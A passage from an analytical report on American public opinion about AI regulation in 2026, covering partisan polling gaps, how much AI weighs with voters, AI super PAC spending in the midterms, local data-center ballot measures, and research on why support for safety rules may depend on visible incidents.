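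This calculation slightly overstates the margin of error because it treats the two surveys as separate samples, although the same people answered both. Some of the error therefore cancels out, and more cancels when people's answers are more stable. For four other questions, Annenberg reported correlations of 0.55 to 0.66 between people's first and second answers. If answers on regulation were as stable as the most stable of those, the margin on the change would still be about 6 points. The Republicans' rise from 53% to 58% is also smaller than its margin of error, which is about 8 points when the surveys are treated as separate samples.

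The estimates for the whole public are more precise but show no clear change either. The share saying "too little" rose by 2.5 points, but the true change could be anything from a 2.1-point fall to a 7.2-point rise.

In the same surveys, opposition to data centers rose from 49% to 61% of all adults, and even the low end of the margin of error is a rise of 6.9 points. Opposition rose 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, well beyond the margin of error for either party. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* notes that New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers as protests spread. The surveys could therefore detect a large change over four months, and they found none of that size on regulation, but they could easily have missed a shift of three or four points.

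Polls differ somewhat on how the parties compare in their opposition to data centers. In a Politico/Public First poll published on July 21, 53% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters. According to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, opposition had grown faster among Democrats, but in Annenberg's surveys it grew at least as fast among Republicans. Opposition to a nearby data center is weak evidence of how people view AI risk. When Quinnipiac gave opponents three possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs and 64% chose water use.

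Sampling error also makes it less certain that most Republicans want more regulation. The spring figure of 53% could have come from a party in which slightly less than half held that view. The summer figure of 58% is stronger evidence of a majority, and Quinnipiac found 59% on a similar question in March, so a majority of Republicans probably do want more regulation, though not a large one. Most of the rest thought the government had done about the right amount (31% of Republicans in the summer survey). Only 9% of Republicans thought it had done too much, compared with 8% of Democrats.

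Results for small groups need even more caution. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the first release of the spring data, reported that 72% of independents said "too little." When the center republished the same survey in August, the figure was 61%. The answers were the same, but the center had changed how it sorted people by party and now counted those who gave no party as independents, which enlarged the group from 115 people to 162.

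### Trust in the government to regulate

Democrats are now less likely than Republicans to trust the US government to regulate AI effectively, a reversal since 2024. That year, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to do so. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026, when Pew surveyed 5,119 adults, the figure had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats.

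The most likely explanation is that Trump replaced Joe Biden, a Democrat, as president in January 2025. In a Fox News poll of January 2026, 63% of voters lacked confidence in federal regulation of AI, about the same as in 2023, but 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were confident. Pew found in March 2025 that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI and 36% trusted the United States, compared with 33% and 54% of Republicans. If trust depends on which party holds the presidency, the pattern would probably reverse again under a Democrat.

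This helps to explain why, in Annenberg's summer survey, the parties differed by only 5 points on whether AI would harm the country, which is within the margin of error, but by 22 on whether the government had done too little. General pessimism about AI can't account for the larger gap. When asked what the government "has done", people may grade the administration, and Democrats have reasons unrelated to AI to grade this one harshly. Their view of the administration can also explain why Democrats have less faith in federal regulators than Republicans do but ask for more regulation. They may want a stronger law and doubt that Trump's officials would enforce it.

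Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their views of AI companies. In 2024, about six in ten in each party lacked confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly. Gottfried and colleagues found that by February 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked that confidence. The Washington Times (2026) describes the same pattern in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of corporate reputations, where the two parties saw AI companies in much the same way in 2024, but Republicans' views have since improved and Democrats' have worsened.

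### How the wording moves the gap

The clearest comparison comes from two questions put to the same people in Annenberg's spring survey. The gap between the parties was 24 points on whether the government had done too little, and 65 points on whether Harris would have done a better or worse job of regulating AI had she been president instead of Trump. On the Harris question, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans answered "better."

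Majorities of both parties roughly agreed about AI, but they hardly agreed at all when the question named Harris and Trump. The two questions ask for different opinions, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment on wording. Annenberg pointed out that the 65-point gap on AI was the smallest among the eight subjects it asked about this way, well below the 76 points on immigration. But the gap on the cost of prescription drugs was almost as small, at 66 points. A better sign of weak party feeling is that 24% of people expected Harris and Trump to do about equally well on AI, more than on any other subject.

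Questions that leave out both the government's record and its leaders bring the parties much closer together.

| What the poll asked, in brief | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should there be more regulation to limit AI's harm to society? | Navigator Research, December 2025 | 63% | 59% | 4 |
| Does the AI industry need regulatory guardrails? | AI Policy Institute, published June 2026 | 82% | 77% | 5 |
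| Should rules put the public interest ahead of innovation? | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Has the government done too little to regulate AI? | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Is the government failing to do enough to regulate AI? | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 88% | 59% | 29 |
| Would Harris have regulated AI better than Trump? | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 73% | 8% | 65 |

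Organizations with political goals ran two of these polls. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority*. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) lists the results, which include 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans in favor of a guaranteed off switch. Few people have a reason to oppose an off switch if they aren't told what it would cost. Navigator Research, a progressive project that advises politicians on their messages, surveyed 1,000 registered voters for *Views of AI and data centers*.

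Sponsorship probably doesn't explain the small gap, though, because Fox News got almost the same result, and it hires one Democratic and one Republican firm to run its polls together. Its May survey asked 1,002 registered voters whether rules should put more weight on protecting the public or on promoting innovation. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 80% of all voters chose protecting the public, and that nearly eight in ten thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Protecting the public is an attractive option whoever runs the poll. In all three polls with small gaps, a Republican could endorse regulation without criticizing Trump.

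Quinnipiac's gap may also be larger because of how it classifies respondents. Pew and Annenberg count people who lean toward a party with that party, but Quinnipiac normally counts them as independents. Its Republicans and Democrats are therefore likely to be more committed partisans.

Some pollsters mention a possible downside of caution, usually losing ground to China. On December 12–15, 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 voters to choose between developing AI carefully and advancing fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, including majorities of both parties, although Republicans were more willing than Democrats to favor speed. In April 2026 Change Research, a left-leaning firm, asked about stricter rules that might let China take the lead. Most voters still wanted the rules, but the firm's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind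 China)* describes "a clear partisan difference," with Republicans more opposed.

Republicans also care more than Democrats about the United States leading in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the country to lead the world in AI, based on a survey of 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026. Opponents of guardrails who cite competition with China are therefore using the argument most likely to persuade Republican voters. The Fox poll suggests it would not persuade most of them, at least when the alternative is caution rather than a specific law.

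### Which remedy?

Republicans and Democrats agree on some remedies. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of each party wanted mandatory safety tests before companies release a model. In *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on July 20 that voters in political battlegrounds also strongly favored a government-designed safety test and a new federal agency for AI. Support for testing in both parties is encouraging for a bill like Hawley and Blumenthal's, but neither poll shows how many people would accept a test that kept a popular product off the market.

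On other remedies, the parties differ over how strict the rules should be. When Quinnipiac asked what the federal government should do about AI-generated images and audio in political ads, only 12% of each party wanted no regulation. Among Democrats, 45% wanted a complete ban and 41% wanted advertisers to disclose the use of AI, while Republicans preferred disclosure to a ban by 51% to 32%. A poll that asked only whether to regulate such ads would have shown almost perfect agreement and hidden the disagreement lawmakers would face when writing a bill.

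Voters are even more evenly divided on working with other countries. In a May Fox News poll, they split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans favored acting alone. In the same poll, the parties were only 6 points apart on protecting the public, so voters who share that goal can still disagree about international coordination.

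Preemption has caused a lot of trouble in Congress, but it barely divides voters by party. When Annenberg asked in the spring who should take the lead on regulating AI, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose the federal government. Only 15% of each party chose the states. Many had no view, including 37% of Republicans. These answers don't show support for preemption, since someone can want the federal government to lead and still want states to be free to add their own rules.

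The preference for Washington is not solid either. In December Fox News had offered voters a longer list of possible overseers, and 28% picked the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. People whose answers change this much when the options change probably have not thought hard about the matter. After another Fox survey in June 2026, Daron Shaw, the Republican member of its polling team, said that opinions on AI's usefulness and regulation "remain fluid," according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*.

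### Has the gap changed since 2023?

In Pew's surveys, the gap between the parties in concern about AI narrowed from 13 points in 2023, when Republicans were more concerned, to 1 point in 2025. Quinnipiac's figures suggest that Democrats had become the more worried party by March 2026, but the two pollsters asked different questions, so their results don't form a single trend. The gap in confidence in the government stayed about as wide between 2024 and 2026, but the more confident party switched. The gap in confidence in AI companies grew from 1 point to 12.

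Support for regulation is harder to track, because none of these pollsters asked both parties the same question about it every year from 2023 to 2026. Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans’ views of artificial intelligence* (2023) shows that Democrats and Republicans were already more worried about too little government regulation of chatbots than about too much. In the 2026 polls, majorities of both parties still wanted more regulation of AI, even though a Republican president had spent over a year arguing for less. The gap between the parties appears to have held across Annenberg's two surveys.

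Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains the only hint that the partisan gap is widening. The gap grew from 4 points in December 2025 to 13 in October 2026, after the July incidents. All of that growth came from Democrats, who rose from 63% to 74%, while Republicans edged up from 59% to 61%. This is much less dangerous to the coalition than a gap that widens because one party withdraws its support.

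## Do voters who want guardrails press for them?

Voters who want guardrails mostly don't press for them, at least when they choose candidates. Majorities of both parties want more regulation of AI, but few Americans name it as the country's biggest problem, and in the 2026 elections people mostly voted based on party and the cost of living. Voters pushed much harder against data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, when local ballots let them vote on that issue alone.

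### Why a large majority can have little effect

Legislators who want to keep their seats care less about how many voters hold an opinion than about how many would change their vote over it. Suppose that 70 of every 100 voters in a district want guardrails, but only 2 would switch their vote away from a candidate who opposed them. If an industry group can persuade 4 voters to abandon any candidate who supports guardrails, perhaps with advertising about something else, the safer choice is to side with the industry. Political scientists call the weight voters give an issue when choosing a candidate its salience, and guardrails in this example have low salience despite broad support.

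Organized groups also keep working between elections. A company that could lose a product has good reason to follow every amendment to a bill, but a voter who mildly favors safety tests does not. California's lawmakers dropped outside audits from SB 53 after industry lobbying, and probably few voters noticed. Wilkins (2026) argues in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* that fear of the industry's money holds back politicians of both parties, even though their voters distrust AI.

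### How much AI weighs with voters

Pollsters measure how much an issue matters to voters in several ways, and the results differ enormously depending on the method. They can ask people to name the most important problem in their own words, or to pick or rate issues from a list. They can also have people choose between candidates who differ on AI and on other things, such as party, to see whether AI outweighs the rest.

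Three polls from October 2026 used the first two methods. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters an open question, while AP-NORC and Gallup used lists. The list results come from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), and the figures for the economy and health care in the last row come from Khatib's *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (2026).

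| Question, in brief | Poll | AI | Other issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the most important problem facing the country? | The Economist/YouGov, October 10–12 | No category of its own | Inflation 22%, economy 12%, health care 2% |
| Which issues are among the most important in your vote? | AP-NORC, October 8–12 | AI 35% | Economy 85%, health care 69%, Iran war 64% |
| Which issues are extremely important to your vote? | Gallup, October 1–19 | Data-center construction 30% | Economy 50%, health care 50%, Iran war 47% |

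The pollsters sorted answers to the open question into 17 named categories, none of them for AI, and only 2% of answers fell under "other." Someone afraid of losing a job to AI may have been counted under "the economy," so a few more people may have had AI in mind. But open questions understate how much voters care about an issue. Only 2% named health care, for example, though voters clearly care about it. Lists overstate concern, because they remind people of issues they might not have thought of and let them choose as many as they like. AI's importance to voters probably lies between the two results, well below that of the economy.

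Support for guardrails is far higher than any of these figures. EconoTimes reports that in a Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults in late September, 91% said that guardrails on AI were important, and 86% wanted independent safety standards even if they slowed progress. If the 91% and AP-NORC's 35% both describe the public accurately, then at least 56% of Americans think guardrails are important but don't count AI among their main voting issues (91 − 35). AP-NORC's own polling shows a similar contrast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% of adults held that view in another AP-NORC poll, published the day AP-NORC began asking about voting issues.

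AI probably mattered more to voters in late 2026 than a year earlier. In December 2025, Navigator Research found that few Americans ranked AI as a top issue and that a majority had heard little or nothing about new data centers. Registered voters were then almost evenly split on having one nearby, with 36% in favor, 32% opposed and 32% unsure. By September 2026, 72% of adults in the Quinnipiac poll opposed having one nearby and 21% supported it. The questions and samples differ, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large change, and Annenberg also recorded a sharp rise in opposition during 2026. None of these pollsters repeated a question about how much AI matters to people's votes, so how much its importance grew is uncertain. Attention to AI might also fade if nothing new keeps it in the news.

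People can worry intensely about AI without changing how they vote. Wilkins describes a September 2026 Politico survey in which more than 2,000 adults were asked to imagine that they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Most said they would stop, including 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans. These answers don't support Wilkins's inference that an anti-AI presidential candidate would easily defeat a pro-AI one, because nobody in the survey had to give up anything to stop AI. A Republican who would shut down a dangerous project may still prefer a pro-AI Republican to an anti-AI Democrat.

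Voters face that choice in real elections. Exit polls found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Some of those candidates may have opposed data centers too, so not every voter had to choose between party and issue. But the result fits the lists, in which AI and data centers rank far below the issues that parties usually fight over. When AP-NORC asked what lawmakers should work on next, Sanders and Catalini (2026) found the same priorities in both parties, as reported in *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress*.

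### Which party do voters trust on AI?

If voters clearly trusted one party more on AI, that party would have a reason to campaign on it, but polls differ on which party that is. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 51% of registered voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose Republicans (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). In September, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge (Axios, September 15). Within a week, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described "a significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters.

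Opinion is unlikely to have swung that far in a few days. Sampling error explains part of the apparent swing. Fox's margin of error is plus or minus 3 points for each party's share but about 6 points for the lead, because respondents who don't choose one party usually choose the other. The Democrats' 5-point lead in April is therefore compatible with no lead.

The answer options matter more. In the Fox poll, 97% of voters picked a party, and 84% of Republicans picked their own. When Navigator Research asked which party people trusted on AI in December 2025, 23% chose Democrats, 25% chose Republicans, and a majority trusted neither or didn't know. Many people who pick a party on AI may therefore just be naming the one they usually support.

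The Democratic lead in September may also have had little to do with AI, since a party that voters prefer on nearly everything will tend to lead on AI too. At about the same time, Rasmussen Reports had Democrats 8 points ahead in its midterm forecast, and ahead even on national security. After the elections, Knox (2026) reported in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* that voters in NBC's exit polls cared most about economics and preferred Democrats on almost every issue.

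Neither party, then, has much of a reputation to defend on AI. This makes it easier for them to sponsor bills together, but it also means neither can count on winning many votes by passing one.

### Political money for and against regulation

Most of the AI money in the 2026 elections came through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Two rival networks dominated, each with a Republican arm and a Democratic one. Leading the Future wants light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest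 donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Supporters of guardrails have organized money of their own, but much of it comes from an AI company and its executives. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

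The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, where Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for Bores, $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries.

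Bores finished second. Every candidate was a Democrat, so party can't explain the result, and the race is a better test than most. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted guardrails could vote for either of them. The defeat therefore doesn't show that voters rejected Bores's views. Nor does it show that Leading the Future's money decided the race, since the other side spent nearly twice as much. The defeat may still worry other legislators, because it shows that they could face $8 million of attacks for writing an AI law.

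The networks grew more cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realized how unpopular it was. A preference for candidates likely to win could also explain the pattern, and the two explanations are hard to separate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

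### The results, and what they can show

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists twelve competitive races in which cryptocurrency or AI groups had spent money and whose results were known by November 4. AI groups spent money in nine of them, some of it during the primaries.

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
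| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R); $612,000 against Buckhout from the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation | Don Davis (D) |
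| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) from another committee focused on AI regulation | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |

Stan reports that Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." The South Carolina race looks like the best evidence for this. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, by Stan's count, supporting the Republican, Graham, and Andrews nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline."

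But Democrats won eight of the nine races, whichever side the AI money was on. They won in Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000, and in Alabama, where Public First had backed the Republican. Democrats also took control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) and had gained a net 262 state legislative seats by November 5 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). In a year like that, most Republicans in close races were at risk of losing with or without help from AI donors.

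Chow also credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats, and some evidence supports this. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). CBS News found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters nationally, though not the most important issue, and that most people who opposed having one nearby voted for Democrats. The exit polls cannot show how many of those people would have voted Democratic anyway. Voters unhappy about the cost of living had a reason to dislike both data centers and the party in power.

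The committees' own win rates are even less informative. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that committees can give small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, then count those victories as their own. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee that was a model for the AI ones, reported a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

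A candidate's win is weak evidence of what voters think of AI, because voters also consider the candidate's party and record on other subjects. Better evidence would come from comparing candidates whom AI groups attacked with others from the same party in similar districts. If the attacked candidates did consistently worse, the groups' spending probably mattered, and if candidates who campaigned for guardrails did consistently better, the issue probably mattered as well.

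The results do show that a candidate can win against heavy spending by the technology industry, at least in a good year for the candidate's party. Brown won despite more than $64 million in cryptocurrency money on the other side. White argues that these committees get much of their influence from lawmakers' fear of them. If so, their losses could make it easier for members of Congress to support guardrails, even if hardly any voters chose a candidate because of AI.

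### Data centers on the ballot

On November 3, voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centers, and they took the restrictive side in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that also covered other kinds of development. Of the 40, Bonatesta counts 27 restrictive measures that passed and 13 pro-development measures that failed. The measures that passed included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters rejected four proposals to rezone land for industrial uses such as data centers. Nine of the 40 measures were only advisory. Opponents of data centers had won all six local votes earlier in the year.

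*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among these voters' concerns. EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac University: "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." Data centers became a political problem without any deaths, so an issue can gain salience without a disaster if people expect it to affect their own bills or communities.

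The form of the vote probably mattered too, because a ballot measure covers one subject and carries no party label. A Republican could vote against a data center without voting for a Democrat, and a voter who ranked data centers tenth among the country's problems could still affect the result. Supporters of federal guardrails can't do the same because the United States does not hold national referendums.

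The 40 victories don't represent the whole country, though. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, which had over 200 data centers, and local disputes tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry. The measures also weren't votes on whether AI is safe. A lawmaker could satisfy many of these voters with a zoning rule or protection from higher electricity bills, without regulating frontier models.

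## Why might support depend on a visible incident?

A visible incident could make AI matter more to voters than it has so far. Psychologists and political scientists offer four reasons to expect this, some better supported than others. People tend to underrate dangers they can't picture, attention to a problem fades even if the problem remains, voters reward politicians more for disaster relief than for prevention, and people may stop believing warnings when nothing happens. But surveys and experiments show that people can worry about AI, and want rules for it, before any disaster.

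### Picturing the danger

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this shortcut the availability heuristic in *Availability* (1973). It usually works, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it misleads people when an example is memorable for some other reason.

In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names, with 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who then judged whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Another experiment used five letters, including K and R, that are more common as the third letter of an English word than as the first. Words that start with a letter are easier to think of than words that have it third, and 105 of 152 people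 thought the first position was more common for most of the five.

Tversky and Kahneman applied the idea to danger in *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1973), suggesting that seeing a house burn down raises someone's estimate of fire risk more than reading about a fire in the local paper. They also wrote that seeing an overturned car temporarily makes accidents seem more likely, and that people may badly underestimate a venture's risks if some of the dangers are hard to imagine. These were illustrations rather than experiments, but research on causes of death gives firmer support. The Read the Sequences essay *Availability* describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, and that homicide was more common than suicide. In fact, disease killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice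 as common as homicide. People probably hear more about murders than suicides, though other explanations are possible.

If people judge AI in the same way, the deaths of young chatbot users should move them more than the chance of losing control of a frontier model. Republican-led states have so far adopted chatbot rules but not frontier rules, which fits this pattern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about human extinction have not produced sustained mobilization, while concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work in advocacy and communications, so they have a professional interest in which messages succeed. The obstacles they list include people's reluctance to think about death and their difficulty in grasping exponential growth. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar difficulty when they gave students five seconds to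 estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The median guess was 512, but the answer is 40,320. People who misjudge growth this badly may also misjudge how soon a fast-improving technology could become dangerous.

However, an imagined example can also be vivid. Tversky and Kahneman noted that an expedition can seem extremely dangerous if someone describes in detail what might go wrong, whatever the true odds. Films have shown AI disasters for decades, and they may already have some of the same effect on public opinion as a real incident.

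In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how such judgments spread. People who know little about a danger take other people's alarm as evidence of it, and people with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Each expression of alarm makes the danger easier to bring to mind, and activists can speed this up by publicizing a well-chosen case. Kuran and Sunstein worried that this often led to heavy spending on small risks.

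On their account, an incident's effect depends partly on who tells the story. Adam Raine's death had far more political influence than you would expect from its scale alone, partly because his father testified to Congress. A larger accident might have no influence if the company kept it quiet.

### Why attention fades

In his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to many problems passes through five stages, a pattern he called the issue-attention cycle.

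1. A bad situation exists and worries experts or interest groups, but the public has hardly noticed.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem.
3. People realize how much a solution would cost, including to those who benefit from the way things are.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue often takes the problem's place.
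5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but agencies and programs created during the second stage may carry on working.

Downs thought public attention was most likely to fade from problems that hurt only a minority, arise from something that benefits many people or a powerful few, and are not exciting enough to hold an audience. AI fits the first two conditions but fits the third less well, because companies keep releasing new models and each release makes news. Attention to AI may therefore fade more slowly than Downs's pattern implies, although people can follow news about AI products without thinking about safety.

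The essay relies on examples, mainly the environment, and not on a statistical test. An issue's stage is also hard to identify until much later. The sharp rise in opposition to data centers during 2026 looks like Downs's second stage, but nobody can yet know whether a decline will follow.

If Downs was right, an incident would give the coalition a limited time to act. Even the Take It Down Act, which was short and had almost no opponents, took more than a year and a half. A frontier law would probably take longer to negotiate, so lawmakers would do better to have a bill ready before an incident. A permanent regulator is more valuable to the coalition than a temporary testing program because it can outlast the public's interest. But California passed SB 53 without a dramatic event, so some laws don't need much public attention.

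### Why prevention wins few votes

Even a politician who expects a disaster may gain little by preventing it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for floods, storms and earthquakes. They combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in nearly every US county. They separated relief spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from spending on preparedness, which included flood defenses, firefighter training and hurricane planning. They tracked each county over time and adjusted for national conditions in each election, so lasting differences between counties could not explain the results.

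Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but preparedness spending brought it no measurable gain. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. Across the country, this came to about $27,000 of relief for each extra vote.

Preparedness was nevertheless a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that spending 1% more on it over two presidential terms, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the following term by about $49.4 million, which is about $7.37 for each dollar spent. Because the protection lasts beyond that term, they put the total savings at about $15 per dollar, assuming that the protection wears out at 6% a year and discounting future savings by 4% a year.

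These estimates give a president little political incentive to prepare. Suppose a president who wants their party to stay in power has $27 million to spend.

| | Spent on relief | Spent on preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Extra votes | About 1,000 | None that Healy and Malhotra could measure |
| Damage prevented in one later term | None measurable | About $199 million |
| Damage prevented in total | None measurable | About $405 million |

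The $27 million in relief still helps the people who receive it. But a president who cares only about votes would choose relief and leave the country exposed to about $405 million of avoidable damage. Federal spending followed this pattern from 1985 to 2004, when the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

If a safety test prevents a catastrophe, voters see only a delayed product and a company complaining about costs. After an AI disaster, however, politicians could win credit for responding, perhaps in part with a new law.

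The comparison has a weakness, though. When Healy and Malhotra separated different kinds of relief, only direct payments to individuals won votes. Relief that served whole communities, such as clearing debris, did no better than preparedness. Voters may have been rewarding whoever sent them money. Guardrails don't give voters money, so they might win few votes even after a disaster.

Researchers also disagree about whether voters undervalue prevention. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for prioritizing prevention was 0.80 among people who had read arguments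 for it and 0.72 among those who had also read arguments for relief. The researchers also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures, so support for prevention extended to actual votes.

Voters may like prevention but rarely hear about it, which would reconcile the two studies. Reporters cover rescue workers and relief checks, not a flood that a levee held back. Politicians may add to the problem by misreading the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarizes research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, legislators typically think the public cares more about disaster relief than preparedness.

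This explanation fits what is known about AI, where large majorities want guardrails but few people base their vote on the issue. It also makes an incident seem less necessary, because publicity could help voters who already value prevention notice who provides it. If voters did not value prevention, the coalition might have to wait for a disaster to change their minds.

### Do false alarms cost belief?

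Weather forecasters have long worried that people will ignore warnings after too many false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found some support for this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate, roughly a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

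Other researchers have found that false alarms have little or no effect. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents of the Carolinas who faced two hurricanes in one summer, and found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on who evacuated for the later storm. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but these residents thought the share was lower. The actual false-alarm rate in their county did not predict whether they said they would take shelter. This doesn't directly contradict Simmons and Sutter's results, because they counted deaths, while Lim and colleagues relied on what people said about themselves. Together, the tornado studies suggest that false alarms can do harm but that people tolerate a lot of them.

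Most warnings about AI have no deadline, so the people who give them can avoid being clearly proved wrong, but they may also never be clearly proved right. A tornado warning, by contrast, expires within hours, and everyone can see whether a tornado came.

A few quiet years should lower people's belief in a warning, but the size of the drop depends on what the warners predicted. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a serious AI harm is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The chance of five years without one is 59% at the higher figure (0.9⁵) and 95% at the lower (0.99⁵). After five quiet years, their belief in the higher figure should fall from 50% to about 38% (0.59 ÷ (0.59 + 0.95)). If the higher figure were 50% instead of 10%, belief in it should fall to about 3%. Someone who predicts disaster almost immediately therefore risks much more credibility than someone who warns of a modest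 but continuing danger.

This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same each year. AI systems have become far more capable, so several safe years with weaker models are less evidence that the next year will be safe. Quiet years can also mean that precautions worked. People still argue about whether that is why the Y2K computer bug did little damage.

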